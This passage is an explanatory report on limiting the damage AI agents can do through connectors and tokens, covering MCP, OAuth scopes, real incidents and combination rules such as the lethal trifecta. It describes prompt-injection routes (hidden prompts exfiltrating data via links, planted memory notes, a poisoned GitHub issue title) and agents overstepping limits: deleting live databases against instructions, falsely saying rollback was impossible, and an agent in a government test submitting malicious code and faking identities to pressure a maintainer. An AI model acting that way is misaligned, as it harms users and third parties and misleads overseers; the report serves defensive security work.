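# Limiting the damage AI agents can do across connected systems, and preventing hidden privilege escalation

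## What can an AI agent reach, and what is its blast radius?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with some independence, to complete a task. Companies now connect agents to the systems that hold their email, customer records, source code, bills and logins. An agent can do harm in any system it can act in, either because the model makes a mistake or because an outsider has manipulated it. An agent's blast radius is the harm it could still cause with all enforced controls in place. Privilege escalation occurs when an agent gains or uses authority beyond what anyone intended for it or its task. Both depend on what the agent can reach, which in practice means the tools it can call and the credentials those tools use.

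### Agents, tools and connectors

A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a record or sending an email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. A user might ask an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The model calls one tool to search the emails, then another to fetch the messages, and then a third to write the file. Each result is added to the text the model works from, so it affects the next step.

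A reviewer can read an ordinary phone app's code and check why the app needs each permission. An agent has no such code to read in advance, because it works out its steps from an instruction in English, and the next instruction may call for different permissions.

A connector is software that links an agent to another system's tools and data. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current version in July 2026, it reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The number of users is far smaller because build systems download the same package repeatedly, but the standard is clearly in wide use.

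In MCP, the agent's application has a client and the connected system has a server. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The client then sends a `tools/call` request, and the server carries out the operation and returns the result.

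Model Context Protocol's specification *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person naming them. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, and developers can design the approval step as they like. A server may also change its list of tools, so its owner can add a tool after a company has approved the connection.

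### Tokens, scopes and whose authority the agent uses

A tool call works only if the system behind it accepts the request, which usually requires the connector to have a credential. The usual kind is an OAuth access token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that before OAuth, a person who wanted one service to use another gave the first service their password for the second. The first service then had far more access than it needed, and the person could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other service that had been given it.

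OAuth replaces the password with a token that stands for a limited set of rights and a limited lifetime. Hardt's example is a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site:

1. The printing service asks for access to the photos.
2. She signs in at an authorisation server that the photo site trusts, and approves the request. The printing service never sees her password.
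3. The authorisation server issues a token to the printing service.
4. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and releases the photos.

A token's rights come in scopes, which GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* defines as "named groups of permissions". An application that needs one permission in a scope receives all of them.

MCP uses the same arrangement, with the agent's client in place of the printing service and the MCP server in place of the photo site. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client sends its token with every request, and the server must check that the token was meant for that server. If the token lacks a necessary scope, the server should return an error that lists what is missing. The client can then ask for a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. This authorisation is optional, however. A connector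 that runs as a local process on the user's machine takes its credentials from its environment instead, so its reach depends on the keys available there.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, a grant is the policy decision that confers permissions, and a credential lets its holder exercise them. The paper defines an agent's effective authority as every pair of operation and resource that the agent can bring about, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. Effective authority matters most for the blast radius because it covers what the agent can cause as well as what someone has formally assigned to it.

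An agent can act as a particular user, with delegated rights, or through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. With delegated rights, its token lets it do no more than that user can. GitHub's personal access tokens work this way. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token has its owner's capabilities, narrowed by any scopes, and stops working on a resource when the owner loses access to it. GitHub recommends its equivalent of a service account, the GitHub App, for long-lived integrations and for work on behalf of an organisation.

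An AI agent can act with a user's delegated rights or through a service account, and neither is safer in every case. An agent with a finance director's delegated rights can reach whatever the director can reach, including systems unrelated to the task. A service account can have much narrower rights, but they stay the same whoever is asking, so a person with few rights may be able to get the agent to use rights the person lacks. This failure is known as the confused deputy.

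### Least privilege, prompt injection and privilege escalation

The standard rule for deciding how much authority to grant is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires, so that a mistake or an attack can do no more damage than those privileges allow.

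Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because their job keeps changing. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is another code-hosting service). Under least privilege, the agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read it but no longer needs to write. Nobody could have written either policy before the user typed the request.

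Outsiders can also change an agent's goal through prompt injection, which is text in a message, document or tool result that makes the agent follow their instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker sent a hidden prompt in a message to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to the user's email. When the user asked for a summary, the prompt made Copilot find private information and encode it in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker.

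Filtering out all instructions would break the agent. The model learns how to use a tool from its documentation, so that text has to affect its behaviour. An agent summarising one issue may also rightly follow a reference to a second one. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have no reliable way to establish where text came from.

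Prompt injection can lead to privilege escalation. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit its own configuration file. Injected text could make it add commands to the list that ran without approval, or add a server the attacker controlled. Editing files is routine for a coding agent, but this edit let the attacker run code on the developer's machine.

### Why a valid credential does not authorise the action

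An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker involved. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security managers, *Agent security in the enterprise*, describes an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it because invoice processing depends on it. The renewal could exceed the agent's authority even if the vendor is permitted and the amount is within the limit.

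OpenAI nonetheless places the contract renewal outside the agent's task, because signing a contract has legal consequences. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone else. Conventional software would stop because none of its rules cover renewals. The agent may pay for the renewal because it infers that renewing helps with its assigned job.

The payment system can correctly verify that the credential is genuine, the vendor is permitted and the sum is small enough, but these checks don't show whether anyone asked the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI writes that "a runtime credential is not task authority". Likewise, connecting an agent to a tool doesn't give it permission to use everything the tool offers.

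OpenAI proposes tying the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for new commitments, while routine invoices go through as before. This is sound, but it depends on someone having written down where the task ends. "Process the invoices" doesn't specify whether keeping the invoicing software running is part of the work, and a company that has never had to spell this out for its staff will have to do so for an agent.

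### Three measures, applied to a customer-support agent

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agents:

- **Reachable surface:** everything the agent can get at, which means data and systems, the actions open to it, and the places it can send things.
- **Effective blast radius:** the harm still possible after security controls are enforced.
- **Maximum completed effect:** the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required.

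The guide gives no formula or unit for any of them, so they work as questions to ask about a particular deployment. For example, a hypothetical software company uses an agent to answer customers' support requests. The agent has its own service account in each of five systems.

| System | What the agent can do | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Read every ticket, post replies, close tickets | None |
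| Customer records | Read every record, change contact details | None |
| Email | Write and send messages from the support address | A member of staff approves each message |
| Billing | Read invoices, issue refunds | The billing system rejects any single refund above $100 |
| Identity system | Look up customer logins, send password-reset links | Links go only to the email address in the customer record |

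The agent can reach every customer's data, though a typical request concerns one customer and perhaps one invoice. It can send that data to any email address, and to anyone who has opened a ticket, because the ticket system forwards replies to the customer. Anyone can put text in front of the model by writing to the support desk.

To estimate the effective blast radius, the company may subtract from this only the harm that a control blocks. Staff approval covers email but not replies on tickets, so the agent could still send one customer's data to another. OpenAI likewise says of an agent that summarises cases and drafts responses that approving the outgoing message does not undo the reading of sensitive records or close other permitted routes. The refund limit caps the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so 5,000 refunds of $100 would cost the company $500,000. An instruction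 such as "never discuss other customers" does not reduce the estimate, because it is only advice to the model.

The maximum completed effect is worse than a stray refund. The agent can replace the email address in a customer's record with an attacker's address and then request a password-reset link. The identity system sends the link because the destination matches the record, and the attacker takes over the account. No person makes a decision at any point. OpenAI does not specify whether a long run of small actions, such as the 5,000 refunds, counts as one outcome or many. It is more cautious to count them as one, because nobody intervenes between the first refund and the last.

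Taking the measures separately shows what each control would achieve. Capping refunds at $2,000 a day would cut the possible loss from $500,000 to $2,000 a day without changing the reachable surface. If a person had to approve every change of address, the agent could no longer complete the account takeover alone. Restricting the records tool to the customer who opened the ticket would reduce both the reachable surface and the harm from disclosure.

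This analysis depends on a complete list of what the agent can do. If the company had overlooked that ticket replies go out by email, it would have counted staff approval as full protection against disclosure.

### How much one broad token carries

The support agent's permissions are laid out system by system, but often a single credential gives an agent access to most of what it can reach. Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub. A coding assistant connects through GitHub's MCP server, and the user authenticates with a "classic" personal access token that has the `repo` scope. That token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools on that repository.

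Counting pairs of operation and resource gives a rough measure of how much more the token allows than the task needs. In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example based on this case, the user has 50 repositories. Forty tools on 50 repositories make about 2,000 pairs, and the task uses two of them, or about a thousandth of what the token allows. The count is crude because not every tool acts on a single repository and a write does more damage than a read.

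The scope also extends beyond code. Under GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, `repo` gives full access to public and private repositories, including their collaborators and webhooks, which are automatic messages to outside addresses. It also covers team memberships and projects that belong to an organisation. The scope cannot give a user more rights than they already have, and deleting a repository requires a separate scope. The first limit gives little protection when the user is a senior engineer with wide rights.

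Agents do use excess authority of this kind. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. They also cite a test of 11 language models across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the models chose a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. The second finding matters even for companies that trust everyone who can write to their agent, because a model that chooses an unnecessarily privileged tool can do damage by mistake.

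Giving an agent fewer tools only partly limits what it can reach. GitHub's connector lets an operator load only named tools, so an agent given two read-only tools cannot write through it (GitHub, 2025). But the classic token behind the connector keeps the same permissions, so those tools can still read every private repository the user can open. If the agent can also run commands on a machine where the token is stored, it can bypass the connector and use the token directly.

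A long list of tools, conversely, may be harmless. GitHub's server hides tools that a classic token's scopes do not cover, but it shows every tool to the holder of a newer "fine-grained" token and relies on GitHub's own interface to refuse forbidden calls (GitHub, 2026). Anyone who estimates reach from the tools on display would therefore wrongly conclude that the fine-grained token reaches further.

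A fine-grained GitHub token lets the user choose specific repositories and permissions, such as reading issues. But every such token can also read all public repositories on GitHub, so text from strangers can still reach the agent. Some developers have a practical reason to keep using classic tokens, because a fine-grained token cannot cover several organisations at once or contribute to a public repository where the user is not a member.

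Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a fine-grained token with read access to only the one repository would have prevented the planted-instruction attack. But the agent could not use that token for the user's next request, to fix a broken build, because the fix requires write access. The request after that might involve a different repository.

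## What damage have connected agents done so far?

Since mid-2025, coding agents have deleted live databases, and attackers have used tokens belonging to AI products to copy data from many companies at once. Much of the detail comes from the companies involved, which know the most about what happened but have reputations to protect.

### Deletions with no attacker involved

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs applications for its users. He had built his app and kept its database on Replit, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent deleted this live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It did so during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system, and despite instructions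 not to proceed without human approval. The freeze did not block the deletion because in practice it was only an instruction to the model.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, just as the agent's claim about the rollback was.

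Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production system. The company responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving rollback and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases limits the damage most, because an agent working on a test copy can no longer reach the live data.

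In April 2026, a similar deletion took PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, offline. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it deleted the production database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that, according to the founder, the call that deleted the database also wiped the backups.

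PocketOS kept its database with the hosting company Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, describes the incident from Railway's side. An AI agent found a long-lived access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete request. The token covered everything in the account. Railway carried out the request immediately, with no way to undo it, whereas a person making the same deletion through the website would have had 48 hours to reverse it.

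Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or to one environment within a project. A token limited to the staging environment should have made the deletion impossible. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice clear and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

Railway says the backups survived and the deletion had only made them look unavailable. It restored the database and now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those that programs request. It also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed list of tools. An agent can still misuse a listed tool or bypass the server with a token stored on the machine, so the claim that the list makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

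Amazon disputes the cause of another incident. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, reportedly went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Kiro* entry summarises the allegation that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes and that it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times, which broke the story, that the AI tools had the same permissions as staff but did not go through the approval that staff normally need (TechRadar, *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*).

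Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted the company about it. It called the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false". Amazon also argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

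Both sides agree that the permissions were wrong. Amazon's comparison with other tools doesn't show whether an engineer with the same permissions would have chosen to delete the environment. But the permissions determined how much damage either an engineer or an agent could do. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

### An agent that any GitHub user could instruct

Those three cases involved no outsiders. In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding assistant, set up an agent to sort the bug reports and requests that people post on its GitHub page. The agent had command-line access, and outsiders could write to it directly. Cline's *Post-mortem* compares this arrangement to giving every GitHub user command-line access.

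The agent had permission to read the code and write on issues, but not to change the code. But it shared temporary storage with the nightly release process, which held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. An outsider who took control of the agent through prompt injection could use that shared storage to get the credentials. A list of the agent's permissions would not have revealed this route, because it ran through another process.

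The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published it on 9 February. The company then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the exposed credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry from which developers install software packages. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

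That version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without the user's consent. Cline found no other changes and describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk. But LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account from the grith.ai blog, according to which OpenClaw has full system access and there were about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package several times. According to the blog, the attacker got the token by planting instructions in an issue title. Cline confirms that this attack was possible but does not describe the theft itself.

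Cline ended the incident by publishing a clean version and revoking the token. It no longer uses long-lived npm tokens, and staff must now check that old credentials no longer work.

### Tokens stolen from AI products

An attacker who has an agent's access token can use it directly, without going through the agent. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors' enquiries into sales leads. It held OAuth tokens for those companies' other systems, including Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of Salesforce data from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

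The connected systems accepted the tokens from whoever presented them, so the attacker did not have to manipulate the chatbot. After copying the data, the attacker searched it for more credentials, including passwords and keys to cloud services. A password that someone had typed into a support case could give the attacker access to a system with no connection to Drift.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google corrected this on 28 August after finding that the attacker had also used Drift's tokens to read email. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) reported on 1 September that the stolen tokens also covered services such as Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, and that nobody had yet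 explained publicly how the attacker got them.

The way companies had set up their email connections limited the damage. The attacker could open only the Google accounts specifically connected to Drift, which Google described as "a very small number", and could not reach other accounts in the same company.

In April 2026, an employee's use of an AI product exposed data belonging to some customers of Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. The employee used Context.ai, a platform that automates business tasks with AI (SiliconANGLE, *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data*, 2026), and had granted it broad permissions in Google Workspace, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*. An attacker breached Context.ai, then took over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel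 account, according to Vercel's bulletin (2026).

From there the attacker reached customers' environment variables, which are settings stored with an application and often include passwords and keys. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, a Vercel option that prevents anyone from reading a variable's value later. Vercel describes the affected customers only as a "limited subset" and a small number of additional accounts. It told them to replace the exposed credentials and warned that deleting a Vercel account would not be enough, because the credentials could still open other systems. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

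### Unsanctioned actions in a government test

Agents can also act against outsiders without anyone telling them to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure everything the models could do.

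In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI found no real-world harm. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases only vigilant people outside the institute, not any technical barrier, prevented a worse outcome.

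The agents used internet access that AISI had deliberately given them for another purpose. They did not break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which AISI ran them. Bhushan's *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (2026) calls this an authority failure and contrasts it with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models defeated the controls on a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One of these went unnoticed for months, much longer than detection took at AISI.

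Going by the figures, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. That rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

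AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. The messages went to real people, but AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against them. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and tighter limits on internet access.

### How common is this?

Published incidents don't show how much damage connected agents have done, because many companies can keep their failures private. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Without the number of agents in use, this count can't be turned into a failure rate. Some reports are poorly supported. For example, TechRadar's October 2026 article *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*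 relied on unnamed sources cited by the newspaper Aftonbladet, while the producers mentioned only a "technical breakdown".

Surveys can include companies that have never disclosed an incident. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Eighty-four percent said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

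Three in four organisations reported at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported an agent connecting to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported an agent accessing data it should not have seen or starting an unapproved action. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen control.

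These answers measure what managers believe about their companies, and about half of those managers cannot audit every action, so they may be missing incidents. The 70% figure could include both companies that let an agent close routine tickets and companies that let it change live systems. Similarly, "issue or warning sign" could mean anything from a blocked request to a deleted database. The survey also cannot show whether companies with tighter permissions suffered less harm. The expert Zorz quotes on the results works for Illumio, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject.

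### Mistakes, manipulation and stolen credentials

The incidents fall into three groups according to who chose the harmful action.

| Cause | Incidents | Who chose the harmful action | Could better model behaviour have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake with excess access | Replit, PocketOS, Amazon (disputed), AISI | The agent | Yes, if the agent had kept to its task |
| Manipulation by outsiders | Cline | An outsider, through the agent | Yes, if the agent had ignored planted instructions |
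| Stolen credentials | Salesloft Drift, Vercel | An attacker using stolen access | No |

AISI's case belongs with the mistakes because no outsider directed the agents and they had more internet access than the task required. It fits imperfectly, since creating fake identities is hard to call a mistake. Cline's case belongs in two groups. Strangers could manipulate its agent, but the altered package was released using a stolen token that still worked eight days after Cline had removed the agent.

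Human approval of an agent's actions could have stopped the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, if the agent could not bypass it. It would not have protected Drift's customers, because the attacker never went through the chatbot. Narrower access would have helped in all three cases.

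## How do permissions that are safe alone become dangerous together?

The customer-support agent described earlier can read customer records and send email. Suppose the company does not yet require staff to approve outgoing messages, and a reviewer considers each permission separately. The reviewer approves access to records because an agent that cannot send anything cannot disclose them, and approves email because an agent that cannot see records has nothing confidential to send. The agent then holds both permissions, so it can email one customer's record to another.

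*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines semantic privilege escalation as a series of tool calls by an agent in which each call's effect is authorised but the combined effect goes beyond the intended scope. This requires no software flaw, and an access-control system that checks one call at a time will allow every call in the series.

Whether a series of permitted actions counts as escalation depends on what the company intended. An agent needs the same permissions to email a customer their own record, which is ordinary service, as to email that record to anyone else, which is a breach.

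The steps can also be weeks apart. Chu constructs a case in which a customer attaches a PDF to a support ticket. The PDF contains an instruction in tiny text to remember to approve a certain user's large refunds without verification, and the agent saves this to its long-term memory. Six weeks later, the agent retrieves the note while handling another ticket and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund, yet the log of each session looks routine.

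### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the best-known rule for spotting dangerous combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

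An attacker can then plant instructions in the content, and the agent may fetch the data and send it. Removing any one of the three stops the attack. Willison prefers this to filtering out malicious text, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets past the filter. The support agent has all three, since strangers write its tickets, it reads customer records, and its ticket replies go out by email.

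Connectors make the combination easy to create by accident. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found 370 with at least one tool that could serve a stage of such an attack. Of these, 121 could bring in outside content, 149 could read private data and 89 could send data over the network, but only two could do all three. A company that reviewed servers one at a time would therefore rarely find the full combination. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, project trackers, email and a customer-support system for everyday work. A malicious instruction in any of them could extract data from all the others.

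Reviewers can easily overlook a channel for external communication. Willison has collected several cases from 2026:

- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, and opening one sent a request to an outside server that could carry data with it.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data only to approved domains, but the list included Anthropic's own. Researchers got the agent to upload files there with an attacker's key, so the attacker could retrieve them.
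- Claude's web-reading tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter, and the agent spelled out its user's name through the links it followed. Anthropic has since closed this route.

For this reason, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests. It does not stop planted instructions from reaching the model, so they can still affect its answers.

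Attacks on recent models are less certain to succeed than the trifecta implies. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which software approves the agent's actions in place of the user. None of 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch a software package whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package.

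Good results on fixed scenarios are also limited evidence that a defence will stop attackers who adapt. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study in which researchers attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their attempts as they went. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks.

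### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. Planted text could also make the support agent issue refunds, and no private data would leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this by widening the third condition to include changing things. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

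- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to check them. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

| Properties kept | Property restricted | Example |
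|---|---|---|
| B and C | Untrustworthy inputs | An internal coding agent that filters its sources by author |
| A and C | Sensitive systems and private data | A research agent in an isolated browser with no logged-in accounts |
| A and B | Changes and communication | A travel assistant that asks the user to confirm each booking |

An agent may also switch from one pair of permissions to another during a session. It could browse the web first, then read internal systems with outgoing communication turned off. Communication has to stay off because instructions the agent picked up while browsing may still be in the text it works from.

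Under this rule, a person would have to approve the support agent's replies, refunds and changes to records. The company could instead limit the agent to the record of the customer who opened the ticket, which would greatly reduce what a malicious ticket could expose. The rule would still require approval, because the agent would still have access to private data.

Willison objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B should be able to change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

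Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection for harm to the user, but leaves out harm to everyone else. For example, the agent that submitted malicious code to a stranger's project during the UK AI Security Institute's test did not need the institute's private data.

Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule would let an agent with B and C work unsupervised, even though such an agent could delete a live database by mistake, as happened at PocketOS.

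Rules about combinations can also miss data that becomes sensitive only when an agent joins it with other data. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a name, a location and a schedule from separate sources, which together can reveal where a person will be and when. A reviewer who marked each source as harmless could wrongly conclude that the agent had no access to private data.

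An agent can do harm using only the tools its task requires. In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill. An attacker's message gives a different account, and the agent pays that account through the expected payment tool. The Rule of Two would require a person to approve the payment, but that person would still have to notice that the account was wrong.

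People often miss problems much more obvious than a dangerous combination of permissions. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command to approve, and only 13.6% refused it, Willison reports. Anthropic used the result to argue for auto mode, so it had an interest in the outcome.

### A proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

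The trifecta and the Rule of Two each describe a particular combination. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the general result that two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe when combined. Spera works for Minerva CQ, and the paper's methods are the subject of a provisional patent.

In an ordinary capability graph, each arrow leads from one ability to another, so the graph cannot directly show that an agent needs two abilities together to gain a third. Spera uses a directed hypergraph, in which each rule has a set of prerequisites and a set of results, and takes effect only when the agent has all the prerequisites.

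The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is every capability an agent starting with A can end up with. We compute it by starting with A and adding the results of every rule whose prerequisites are present, repeating until nothing new appears. A is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The proof needs only three capabilities, and the account takeover from the support-agent example can supply them:

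- u₁: change the email address in a customer's record
- u₂: send a password-reset link to the address in the record
- f: take over the customer's account, which is forbidden.

The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. The closures are then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

The result applies both to two agents that work together and to two permissions held by one agent. Safe permissions cannot become dangerous together in a graph where every arrow starts from a single capability, because each capability the combined set can reach is then also reachable from one of its parts alone.

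Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new and that security researchers have studied escalation through combined capabilities for decades. An ordinary graph can also represent the example if it includes an artificial node meaning "has both". Still, the theorem implies that a company that checks permissions only one at a time has no guarantee that the whole set is safe, however careful each check is.

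#### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if the agent loses any one of them. Removing a capability never makes a safe set unsafe, so a set is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one minimal unsafe set.

Suppose the support agent could also read any customer's record and reply on any ticket, two permissions that together allow disclosure. The agent would then have four permissions containing two minimal unsafe sets. One pair allows disclosure, and the other allows account takeover. Of the 16 possible combinations of permissions, nine are safe, and none of those nine contains more than two permissions. For each pair, the company must therefore remove one permission or add a control that breaks the rule connecting the two.

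#### How hard the calculations are

The time needed to compute a closure grows roughly in proportion to the size of the hypergraph, so software can check one proposed set of permissions quickly. Spera proves that deciding whether a set produces any capability through a joint rule is P-complete, meaning a computer can answer the question efficiently, but dividing the work among many processors probably won't make it much faster.

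Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is "coNP-complete", which would mean that a fast method probably doesn't exist. This appears to be wrong, because software can compute the closure of the set to confirm that it is unsafe, then leave out one member at a time and check that the rest are safe. A set of ten capabilities needs only 11 fast calculations.

Listing every minimal unsafe set can be much harder, because there may be too many. If a harmful outcome takes 20 steps and the agent has two interchangeable tools for each step, those 40 tools form more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

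Another of Spera's theorems fails on the three-capability example above. It states that a new capability adds less to the closure as the agent's existing set grows, and Spera relies on this to guarantee that a simple method of choosing capabilities works well. But adding u₂ to an empty set enlarges the closure by one capability, while adding it to a set that contains u₁ enlarges the closure by two. Neither error affects the central result, which a reader can verify by hand.

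The framework also has a practical limit. It records only whether an agent has a capability, so it does not distinguish one $100 refund from 5,000 of them.

#### How common joint dependencies are

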